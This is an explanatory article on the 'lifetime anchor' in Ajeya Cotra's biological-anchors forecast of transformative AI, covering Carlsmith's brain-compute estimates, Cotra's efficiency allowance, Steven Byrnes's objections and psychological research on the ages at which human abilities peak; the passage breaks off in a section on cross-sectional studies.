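# Human lifetime learning as an anchor for AI compute and capability forecasts

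## Background: forecasting AI from the human brain

Some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from biology. The forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, or how much evolution took to produce one, and uses that amount as a guide to what a very capable AI system would need. The forecaster then uses trends in the price of computing and in companies' spending on it to estimate when such a system might arrive. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, and the "anchors" are the biological quantities Cotra reasoned from. One of them is the computation a person's brain performs while the person grows up.

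The approach is older than Cotra's report. In the 1990s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the computing power of the brain and tracked the falling price of computers. They expected human-level AI once a machine as powerful as a brain cost $1,000 or $10,000, which they put between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she thought those dates were too early because they left out the cost of finding a program that makes such a machine behave like a brain. In present-day AI, that search is called training, and Cotra's report is mostly an attempt to estimate its cost.

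### Training, parameters, tokens and FLOP

A programmer can write exact instructions for looking up a name in a database, but nobody can write them for telling a photograph of a dog from one of a cat. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes the alternative, which is to start with a neural network whose internal settings are random, feed it a million labelled pictures, and adjust the settings after each guess to make the right answer a little more likely next time. This process is called training. The settings are called parameters, and the network with its parameters is called a model. People often compare parameters with synapses, the connections between nerve cells, because learning changes the strength of both.

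A language model trains on text in much the same way, except that the correct answers come from the text itself. The model predicts the next token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The training program then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had roughly 10¹¹ parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

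Researchers measure the arithmetic a neural network performs in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition every time the network processes an input, so a larger model uses more compute per input. It also needs more examples to train its parameters, so its training compute grows for both reasons.

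FLOP measures an amount of computation, like the distance a car has travelled, while FLOP/s measures its speed. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP. A supercomputer running at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need about a million seconds to do that much computation, or just under twelve days. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training would have cost about a million dollars at that year's prices.

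### How much computation, and who can pay for it

Forecasting AI from computation requires estimating how much computation it would take to train the AI in question using the methods known today, and when some company or government will be able and willing to pay for that much.

The question of payment is easier because there are trends to extend, and Cotra used three. First, algorithms improve, so the same result takes fewer operations. Hernandez and Brown had found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every sixteen months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, for the harder problem. Second, computing gets cheaper, and she assumed its price would halve about every two and a half years. Third, spending grows. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025 and the figure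 to double every two years after that, up to a ceiling of 1% of the annual output of the world's largest economy.

*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's walk-through of the report on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the cost of a 10³³ FLOP training run, a figure near the middle of Cotra's range, at ten quadrillion dollars in 2020 prices, many times the money in the world. Better algorithms and cheaper chips, at the rates Cotra assumed, would cut that cost more than a hundredfold in a decade. The forecast date is the year when the growing budget for training covers the cost.

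The report bases its forecast on computation partly because, as the research group Epoch AI notes in a guide to the report, computation has a standard unit, while data and algorithms do not. Another argument is that several methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them at scale. However, Cotra told Filan that a shortage of suitable data or training environments could delay transformative AI after the computation became affordable, and that a collection of specialised systems could bring it about sooner than any single large model.

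### Transformative AI

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, so that people could recognise it without first agreeing on what intelligence is. The effect has to be at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution, which would mean the world economy growing about ten times faster than it does now. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts this growth at 20–30% a year, and Cotra described it to Filan as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The definition leaves open whether the AI has feelings, and whether it is one program or many.

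It is hard to work out from a growth rate how large a model to train, so Cotra pictured something more concrete. Her "virtual human" was a single model that could do whatever a person working remotely can do, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She argued that many copies of such a model would be enough to transform the economy. She did not think the match had to be exact. A transformative model might be unable to do some things people do competently, far exceed them at others, and be somewhat less capable overall.

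### The six anchors

Cotra's central estimate of the brain's speed, which comes from work by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Two of her anchors add up computation that brains have already performed, over a lifetime or over the course of evolution. The other four use the brain's speed to decide how large the model should be, and then work out what training a model of that size would cost. For these she allowed ten times the brain's speed, on the view that machines designed in 2020 were less efficient than brains. The cost then follows from a formula:

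training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time, a figure based on human reading speed. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples the model needs, with K and α estimated from past training runs. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so doubling the parameters requires about 1.7 times as many examples. Computation per subjective second normally doubles too, so total computation grows by a factor of about 3.5.

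H, the effective horizon length, was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. It measures how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word can be scored immediately. A game of StarCraft may take ten minutes to finish, and an attempt at a hard mathematics problem can take an hour before it is ready to check. If the skills that matter can be judged only after months, each training example requires months of computation. Cotra therefore split the neural-network anchor into three versions, with typical horizons of about half a minute, nine hours and a year.

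Each weight in the table is the probability she gave that the hypothesis correctly describes the least computation needed to do the job with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Hypothesis | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a human brain performs from birth to age 32, multiplied by an allowance for less efficient machines. | 10²⁷, or 10²⁸ after Cotra discounted amounts that companies could already afford | 5% |
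| Neural network, short horizon | A model of roughly brain size can learn what it needs from tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes. | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model runs at about the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, some 750 million, and each example lasts years. | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A model of roughly brain size needs tasks that give feedback after hours or days. | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
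| Neural network, long horizon | A model of roughly brain size needs tasks that give feedback after months or years. | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than any of the anchors would suggest. | no estimate | 10% |

The medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, a span of thirteen orders of magnitude, so the weights matter a great deal. Cotra called setting them the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and most of the criticism she received was about them. Some readers thought the lifetime anchor would prove right, while others doubted that less compute than the evolution anchor would be enough. She gave the lifetime anchor the least weight because AI models had consistently needed far more examples than people to learn a comparable skill,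 and because such a low estimate implied that some company could probably have trained a transformative model already.

Combining the anchors with the spending trends gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Announcing the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". In March 2026, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) called the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s but said its date in the 2050s was no longer plausible.

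### Two uses of a human life

The lifetime anchor takes the total computation a person's brain performs while growing up, which is its rate of computation multiplied by the years to adulthood, as an indication of how much a machine would need to learn as much. Cotra's report also uses human lives to set its longest horizons. These run to 32 years, which she chose because it exceeds the time a person needed to grow up and have children in the conditions in which humans evolved.

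Treating a life this way involves assumptions about how people develop. Cotra supposed that an intelligent person takes about 32 years to get from infancy to "their peak level of productivity". But memory, vocabulary and judgement may peak at different ages, and people may not do their best work in their early thirties. The calculation also counts a year of infancy the same as a year of professional training, though skill may build up unevenly, depending on what a person practises and for how long. It is also unclear how much people see, hear and read by adulthood, and whether this can sensibly be compared with a count of tokens. Finally, if evolution has already equipped the infant brain to pick out faces, objects and the patterns of language, then some of the learning took place over hundreds of millions of years before birth, and counting only a single lifetime leaves it out.

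Forecasters also use a human life as a standard of performance. Cotra's virtual human is one example, and surveys that ask AI researchers for dates do the same. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* discusses a survey whose milestones include translating as well as a fluent non-expert and handling telephone banking as well as a human. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI experts when machines would outperform humans at all tasks, and the median answer was 2062. Karnofsky's standard is the hardest things people do, such as learning science from teachers and textbooks and then adding to it.

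A standard that compares AI with human performance needs to specify whose performance counts. An amateur translator, a bank clerk and a research scientist would set very different standards, and nobody is good at all tasks. The comparison could be with a typical adult, a trained professional, or the best person alive at each task. It also depends on that person's age, their years of practice and how much time they get. Such a standard treats human ability as steady enough to measure against, although the same person may do better or worse at thirty than at sixty, depending on the task.

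The lifetime anchor uses the human brain both to measure learning and to set a standard of performance. It counts 32 years of learning, ending at peak productivity, so the total depends on a judgement about what level of adult performance to use as the endpoint.

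## The calculation: brain speed, years of learning and an allowance for efficiency

The lifetime anchor is the product of three numbers:

required FLOP = brain FLOP/s × seconds of learning × efficiency allowance

The efficiency allowance accounts for the fact that a machine may need more or less computation than a brain to learn as much. Cotra used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for brain speed, 10⁹ seconds for learning time and a factor of 1,000 for efficiency. The learning time is by far the most certain of these numbers.

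### From 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁸

A billion seconds is a little under 32 years, counting nights as well as days. Cotra considered starting the count at conception, when the body begins turning its genetic instructions into a brain, but nine months more or less makes no real difference. Speed times learning time is then

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

A requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP is ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. At the 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that much compute would have cost about $10 million. Google's language model PaLM had exceeded it by 2022, with a training run that Epoch AI estimated at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Multiplying by the efficiency allowance of 1,000 raises the requirement to 10²⁷ FLOP and the cost to $10 billion.

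These are the middle values of the probability distributions Cotra used. Her distribution for the allowance has a median of about 1,000 and a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a longer tail on the high side. If the lifetime hypothesis is right, there is an even chance that a thousand times one brain's lifetime computation would be enough, but the requirement could also be far larger.

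A distribution that wide also covers amounts of computation that companies had already used by 2020, or could easily have bought. Cotra thought those amounts were unlikely to be enough, since nobody had trained a transformative model with them. She set the probability of anything below 10²³ FLOP to zero, left anything above 10²⁷ unchanged, and used a sliding scale in between, so that 10²⁵ kept about half of its original probability. This removed about 30% of the distribution, all of it from the lower half. After she rescaled the rest, the median moved to what had been about the 65th percentile, rising from 10²⁷ to roughly 10²⁸ FLOP.

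The requirement of 10²⁸ applies to 2020 methods. For later years, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve it every three and a half years until it had fallen a hundredfold, to 10²⁶, which would take about 23 years.

Some summaries of the report combine these steps. Epoch AI's guide goes from the brain's speed to 10²⁷ FLOP without showing the 10²⁴ or the factor of 1,000 in between. Someone who quotes "the lifetime anchor" may mean 10²⁴, 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Epoch AI's guide also gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%, while Cotra's text has them the other way round.

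### How Carlsmith estimated the brain's speed

The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which asked how fast a computer would have to be to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warned that neuroscience has no consensus on the question.

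Carlsmith claimed only that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably "enough" to do the brain's job. A better design might need less, and because the brain works differently from a digital computer, it is not even clear what it would mean to ask how many FLOP/s it is "equivalent" to. The lifetime anchor treats the figure as the brain's actual rate of computation, which is a stronger reading than Carlsmith gave it.

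#### Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which he explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). It starts from the idea that what happens inside a brain cell affects a person's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

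The main signals are spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a neuron (a nerve cell) to its synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thought a neuron most plausibly fires between once every ten seconds and once a second on average, which would mean that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second.

Each arriving spike makes the receiving neuron a little more or less likely to fire. A simple model can represent that effect with about one FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100, in case the real process is more complicated, and this gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

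A model also has to compute when each neuron fires, for which he allowed between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The upper figure would be enough to run a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the electrical currents through the cell's membrane. He expected many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

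Learning also requires computation, because experience changes the strength of synapses and causes some to grow and others to die. Various models of these processes fit within the same range, and some of the changes happen slowly enough that a computer would not have to calculate them often. But Carlsmith called learning a significant source of uncertainty. That uncertainty matters more for the lifetime anchor than for his own question, because the anchor is based on a brain that learns for 32 years.

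This count leaves out other brain signals, including chemicals that spread between cells, electric fields, and activity in cells other than neurons. Carlsmith accepted that some of these may be important for what the brain can do, but he doubted that they would add much to the total, because each is slower than ordinary spikes, less precisely aimed, less common, or less clearly involved in performing tasks.

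The result could still be too low or too high. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues modelled a neuron with a deep neural network that takes so much computation that modelling a whole brain this way might need 10²¹ FLOP/s. The precise timing of spikes may also matter more than the simple models assume. The result could be too high because neurons are noisy and many of them seem to do overlapping work, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. Evolution was also limited by the brain's volume and energy use, and could never redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure more convincing, though he noted that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

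#### Other ways to reach a figure

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, which he took to be the retina's job, requires 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changing light. Neural networks that predict how its output cells fire need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Carlsmith was very unsure about those numbers, and suspected that the networks do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

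He also looked at the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, which has 1–10% of the brain's neurons. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling up by the visual cortex's share of neurons would put the whole brain at 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. This is surely too low, because the visual cortex does much besides classifying pictures and the network still makes mistakes that people do not. How much to add for this is largely guesswork. Carlsmith took the visual cortex as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

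Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 would be enough for at most about 2 × 10²² erasures a second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the brain's work requires more FLOP/s than this kind of limit allows, although he did not consider the argument conclusive.

The last method, which he discussed only briefly and did not vet, compares brains with computers by how much they communicate internally. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many messages pass along the brain's connections each second, then looked at the ratio of FLOP/s to message-passing capacity in existing computers. If brains have the same ratio, they perform between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

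Several of these ranges overlap around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, but the overlap is less reassuring than it looks because many earlier estimates, like Carlsmith's, multiply synapses by firing rates. In 1989 Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by ten impulses a second and got 10¹⁶, and in 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations a second and got 2 × 10¹⁶. Carlsmith pointed out that if this method is mistaken, none of these estimates is a good guide.

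The level of detail a model needs makes a much bigger difference. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if the model represented only populations of neurons, and 10⁴³ if it tracked individual molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus seemed to lie between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. The participants wanted to reproduce a brain, but a forecaster only needs to estimate the computing power for a machine that can do what a brain does.

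### What a change in each number does

The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in any of them changes the result by the same factor. Halving the learning time from 32 years to 16 halves the compute requirement, a change of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Counting only 16 waking hours a day lowers it by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for a shorter period in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), calling 30 years "way overkill". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a person.) He observed that the smartest 15-year-olds are better programmers than most adults, and that they have not spent every minute of their lives learning efficiently. People peak at different ages in different skills, so no single figure is right. Using 15 years instead of 30 lowers the requirement by only about half.

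The estimates of the brain's speed vary far more. The table multiplies each of them by 10⁹ seconds, with no efficiency allowance.

| Method | Brain speed (FLOP/s) | Computation over 10⁹ seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting spikes and synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10²² to 10²⁶ |
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ |
| Retina, from neural-network models | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ |
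| Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Energy limit | at most about 2 × 10²² | at most about 2 × 10³¹ |

Even the range that Carlsmith favoured for brain speed spans a factor of ten thousand. The learning time is far less uncertain, since a range that wide would run from a little over a day to 32 years.

At the rates Cotra assumed for algorithms, prices and spending, the gap between cost and budget halves about every ten months. Halving the learning time therefore brings the forecast date forward by about ten months, while assuming a brain speed of 10¹³ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵ brings it forward by five to six years.

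Training need not take 32 years of real time, because the seconds in the formula are seconds of experience, and a fast machine can get through many of them in one second. Byrnes calculated that the hardware DeepMind used to train AlphaStar in 14 days would take about 140 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which means getting through roughly 80 seconds of experience every second. This assumes that the work can be divided among many chips as easily as AlphaStar's could.

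### Why Cotra multiplied by a thousand

Cotra assumed that a machine would need ten times the brain's speed for the anchors based on neural network size. She thought the penalty should be larger for the lifetime anchor, and chose a factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily".

Cotra's most direct evidence was how much experience AI models need. In 2020, she estimated that GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read nonstop in about 100 lifetimes. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar on about 10,000. None of these systems was close to transformative, and she saw no reason to expect a more capable one to need much less.

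Many lifetimes of experience do not always require many lifetimes of computation, though. AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of play, but its training took 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what one brain performs in a lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The total was this low because its network performed only about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of play, a hundred-thousandth of the brain's rate. For the allowance to reach 1,000, a model would have to be large and also need a lot of data.

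Cotra expected that combination because larger models need more examples. With her exponent of 0.8 for data, a model ten times larger takes about 60 times as much compute to train, which she rounded to 100. Allowing a factor of ten for the model's speed therefore already implies a factor of 60 to 100 for training.

She also relied on a brief comparison of natural and human-made devices by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers. A dialysis machine, for instance, uses a few hundred times as much energy as a kidney. Solar panels capture sunlight slightly more efficiently than plants, but they take about ten thousand times as long to repay the energy that went into making them. In general, Christiano found that human devices use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts and are 1,000 to 100,000 times as costly to manufacture. Cotra thought the brain's speed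 was more like a running cost and its lifetime of computation more like a manufacturing cost, which suggested a larger penalty for training than for speed.

This is her weakest reason. The comparison covers a handful of devices, and the energy needed to build a solar panel has little to do with the number of operations needed to train a neural network.

Finally, a machine needs extra learning to acquire what evolution has built into a baby's brain, or its designers have to find a way to build it in. Cotra expected this to add somewhat to the computation even if it turned out to be fairly easy.

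### Why the anchor got a weight of only 5%

Cotra doubted the result even after multiplying it by 1,000, because her formula for neural networks gave much larger numbers. Her example was a model with 10¹⁵ parameters that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience. Judging by past training runs, such a model needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 examples, where P is the number of parameters. Even if each example lasts only one second, training takes about 1.7 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than ten thousand times the adjusted estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP.

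Cotra saw two ways the lifetime anchor could still be right. First, a transformative model could be much smaller than a brain, running at perhaps 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per second of experience, and could learn from tasks that give feedback within about ten seconds. With 10¹² FLOP per second and 10¹² parameters, the formula gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But this would require tasks with quick feedback to teach everything that matters, and engineers to design something far more efficient than the brain, which she knew of no good reason to expect. Second, a large model could need far less data than the trend predicts, but she knew of no plausible way to achieve that within the two to five years of work that her estimate allowed for.

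Cotra also argued against the hypothesis on economic grounds. If it were right, spending a few tens of millions of dollars, or at most about a billion, would have had a good chance of producing a transformative model in 2020, and investors had apparently failed to notice. World economic growth would then jump from about 3% a year to about 30% without passing through intermediate rates, whereas most technologies advance more gradually. She would have expected AI to be earning much more already if the hypothesis were right, though she did not think that markets are always right or that progress is always smooth.

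She described this argument as an update of almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, but the 30% of probability she removed is closer to a factor of 1.4. The 5% is a judgement and does not come from any calculation in the report.

The economic argument applies only to methods that companies already had. It provides little evidence about undiscovered methods, and Byrnes based his reply on this limitation.

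### Byrnes's objections to the allowance

Byrnes asked what the cost of training would be if human intelligence came from a particular learning algorithm very different from those in today's neural networks. He assumed that people could understand this algorithm and that somebody would eventually work it out, though nobody had yet. He said he did not quite believe these assumptions, and he offered no evidence for them.

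On these assumptions, Cotra's evidence about data is much weaker. GPT-3 and AlphaStar needed many lifetimes of experience because they learned differently from the brain, and a machine that learned as the brain does would presumably need about as much experience as a person. Companies' failure to train such a model would also be unsurprising, because the algorithm it required did not exist.

#### Counting inefficiency twice

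Byrnes then argued that multiplying by another 1,000, on the grounds that human-made devices are generally worse than natural ones, counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s starts from neurons and synapses and works out how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same job, so it already includes the inefficiency of doing the brain's work on a chip.

He illustrated this with electricity. If a computer performs 5 × 10⁹ FLOP for each joule of energy, then 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the computer is ten thousand times less efficient. Nobody would then multiply by another 1,000 because human devices tend to be inefficient, and conclude that the computer needs 200 megawatts. (Byrnes later noted that real computers may perform far fewer operations per joule, but the logic is the same with any figure.)

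This is a good argument against using Christiano's comparison, because those ratios are mostly about energy, and forecasters already include energy and hardware when they convert FLOP into dollars. It is a weaker argument against the allowance as a whole. Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to run something as capable as a brain, including the changes by which it learns, assuming someone has the right software. He did not estimate how much extra experience a machine needs when its learning algorithm is worse than the brain's. Cotra was asking how much compute training would take with the methods of 2020, which needed far more experience than people do. Whether 1,000 is too high therefore depends mostly on whether transformative AI will learn the way brains do.

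#### An allowance below one

Byrnes went further and guessed that the allowance should be far below 1, at least once engineers had spent a few years improving the algorithm. If a computer simulates the brain's neurons and the neurons carry out a learning algorithm, the allowance is 1 by definition. But a programmer who understands the algorithm can run it directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take vastly longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

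His example from the nervous system is a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm. A simple one might have 30 neurons passing a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating it means tracking all the neurons and their connections, but a programmer could replace the circuit with one line of code that computes a sine wave. Byrnes added that chips are about ten million times faster than brains at each step. A program can therefore use methods that take many quick steps in a row, which slow neurons working in parallel can't use.

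The example is favourable because it is easy to see what the circuit does. Nobody knows this for most of the brain, and some of its circuits may have no simpler substitute. Carlsmith reports that Christiano expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks, in ways that use most of its resources. If so, an allowance far below 1 could be right for many abilities but too low for a machine that has to match people at everything. The same arguments do apply to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, since Carlsmith never presented it as a minimum.

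Byrnes thought it plausible (more than 25% likely) that training such a model from scratch would cost less than $10 million. The date would then depend on when somebody discovered the algorithm and how long it took to develop it into a working product, rather than on the price of computation. He compared this development time with the seven years between AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that the next such development would take three to six years, because much of the equipment and expertise would carry over.

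### Training on one gaming card

By 2025 Byrnes had made his estimate more concrete, guessing that AI as capable and fast as a person would need only one consumer gaming GPU, even for training from scratch. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip used for both video games and AI training.

His guess requires an efficiency allowance well below 1. According to Carlsmith, a V100, a GPU that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. By Cotra's figures, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, which would take a V100 more than 300 years. To finish in one year, the training would have to fit into about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one three-hundredth of the brain's total.

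Memory is another difficulty, because storing even one byte per synapse in the brain would take at least 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming graphics card holds. Byrnes's estimate can be right only if the brain's algorithm can work without most of that detail, just as the sine wave can be produced without the 30 neurons.

A critic argued in 2026 that learning as efficiently as people do would probably take more computation than AI systems use now. On this view, people learn from so few examples largely because they start with a great deal already in place and have very large brains that rehearse experience internally. Most ways of giving a machine those advantages would add to the computation needed to train and run it. Byrnes replied that his low figure comes mainly from his estimate of how much computation the brain does, rather than from how few examples people need.

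## When human abilities rise, level off and decline

Cotra's lifetime anchor stops counting at age 32 because she assumed that an intelligent person reaches peak productivity at about that age. Psychologists who tested people of different ages found that abilities peak at anywhere from the late teens to about 70, depending on the ability. The anchor also counts every year equally, although a child's brain uses energy at a different rate from an adult's and learns some things more easily.

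### Fluid and crystallised ability

Psychologists often divide mental abilities into two groups. Fluid ability is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a series of shapes. It usually includes thinking quickly and holding information in mind, and it depends little on prior learning. Crystallised ability is the knowledge and skill that people build up through learning, often measured with a vocabulary test. The division is rough. Forsberg, Belletier and colleagues (2025), in *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing*, point out that memory and speed, which change a great deal with age, appear to be statistically distinct from skill at solving new problems.

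Crystallised ability matters more for the lifetime anchor, because the anchor is about learning. If people react fastest at 19, that may only show when their nervous systems finish maturing, so it is weak evidence about how much experience they needed.

Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine looked for the peak age of many separate skills in *When does cognitive functioning peak?* (2015). They started with decades-old results from the Wechsler scales, standard tests of intelligence and memory covering about 30 skills. The peaks "were all over the place", Hartshorne told MIT. The researchers then put several of the tasks online, added a test of reading other people's emotions, and collected results from 48,537 people.

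Raw speed peaked at 18 or 19 and immediately began to fall. Short-term memory improved until about 25, levelled off until about 35, then declined. People were best at reading emotions in their forties or fifties. Vocabulary kept growing into the late sixties or early seventies. Scientific American's *When Does Intelligence Peak?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that there may be no age when people perform best on most tasks.

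Even accounts of the same results give peak ages that differ by several years. Harvard Gazette's *Smarter by the minute, sort of* (2015) reports that working memory is still rising in the late twenties to early thirties. When a curve is nearly flat near its peak, small differences in data or method can shift the estimated peak age considerably.

*Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) gives average scores by age, which show how flat the curves are. It uses results from 1,660 Americans aged 20 to 90, whom the publisher of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale tested in 2023 and early 2024 to set the norms for its fifth edition, the WAIS-5. Younger Americans have had more schooling than older ones, so the researchers reweighted each age group to match the education mix of people aged 25 to 34. On their scale, that group averages about 100, and the standard deviation,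 a measure of how far people typically differ from the average, is 15 points.

| WAIS-5 score, adjusted for education | 20–24 | 30–34 | 45–54 | 65–69 | 75–79 | 85–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 103.5 | 100.3 | 97.2 | 88.3 | 80.8 | 73.2 |
| Fluid reasoning | 101.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 78.1 |
| Working memory | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 83.5 |
| Verbal comprehension | 100.9 | 101.0 | 103.7 | 103.3 | 103.5 | 94.1 |
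| Full-scale IQ | 101.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 92.7 | 88.2 | 79.3 |

Processing speed falls from the youngest group onwards, while verbal comprehension is highest at 45 to 54 and does not fall much until the late seventies. But full-scale IQ, which combines these abilities, drops by only 3.3 points between the early twenties and the early fifties, less than a quarter of a standard deviation. People of the same age differ by far more than that. On this evidence, a forecaster who needs the general ability of an average adult could use almost any age from 20 to 54.

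*Cognitive performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations* (Heiskanen, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2024) reports how 6,486 Finns aged 7 to 92 performed on the same set of touchscreen tests. Overall performance was highest in the twenties. Learning and memory, tested by asking people to recall which box had held which pattern, peaked earlier than working memory and information processing.

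### An index that peaks near sixty

People tend to earn the most and hold their most senior posts between 50 and 60, decades after speed and reasoning start to decline. In 2025, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski set out to explain why. *When do humans reach their psychological peak?* (Petrova, 2026) describes how they converted published age curves for intelligence, personality, emotional intelligence, financial literacy, moral reasoning and several other traits to a common scale and combined them into a weighted index. The index peaked in people's late fifties.

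They tried two sets of weights. The first put 55% on conventional intelligence tests and 45% on core personality traits, and the combined score peaked near age 60. The second moved some of that weight to skills such as financial literacy and moral reasoning, and the score peaked between 55 and 60. The choice of weights made more difference in old age. With the first set, 85-year-olds scored far below 18-year-olds, and with the second they scored about the same.

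Both sets give substantial weight to traits that improve late in life. *Worried about turning 60?* (Gignac, 2025) puts the peak for conscientiousness at about 65 and for emotional stability at about 75. An index based only on speed and reasoning would instead peak in the early twenties. The peak age therefore depends heavily on the weights, even though the two sets that Gignac and Zajenkowski chose happen to agree.

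The common scale also lets a gain in conscientiousness cancel an equally large loss in reasoning, but whether the gain makes up for the loss in practice depends on the job. A company may well want an AI system as dependable as a 60-year-old manager, but the index does not show that becoming that dependable takes 60 years of learning.

### Separating age from year of birth

These curves come mostly from cross-sectional studies, which compare people of different ages at one time. A 65-year-old tested in 2012 was born in about 1947 and a 25-year-old in about 1987, so they went to different schools and grew up with different jobs, books and medicine. If each generation left school reading slightly better than the one before, a cross-sectional study would show reading getting steadily worse with age, even if nobody's reading changed after the age of 20.

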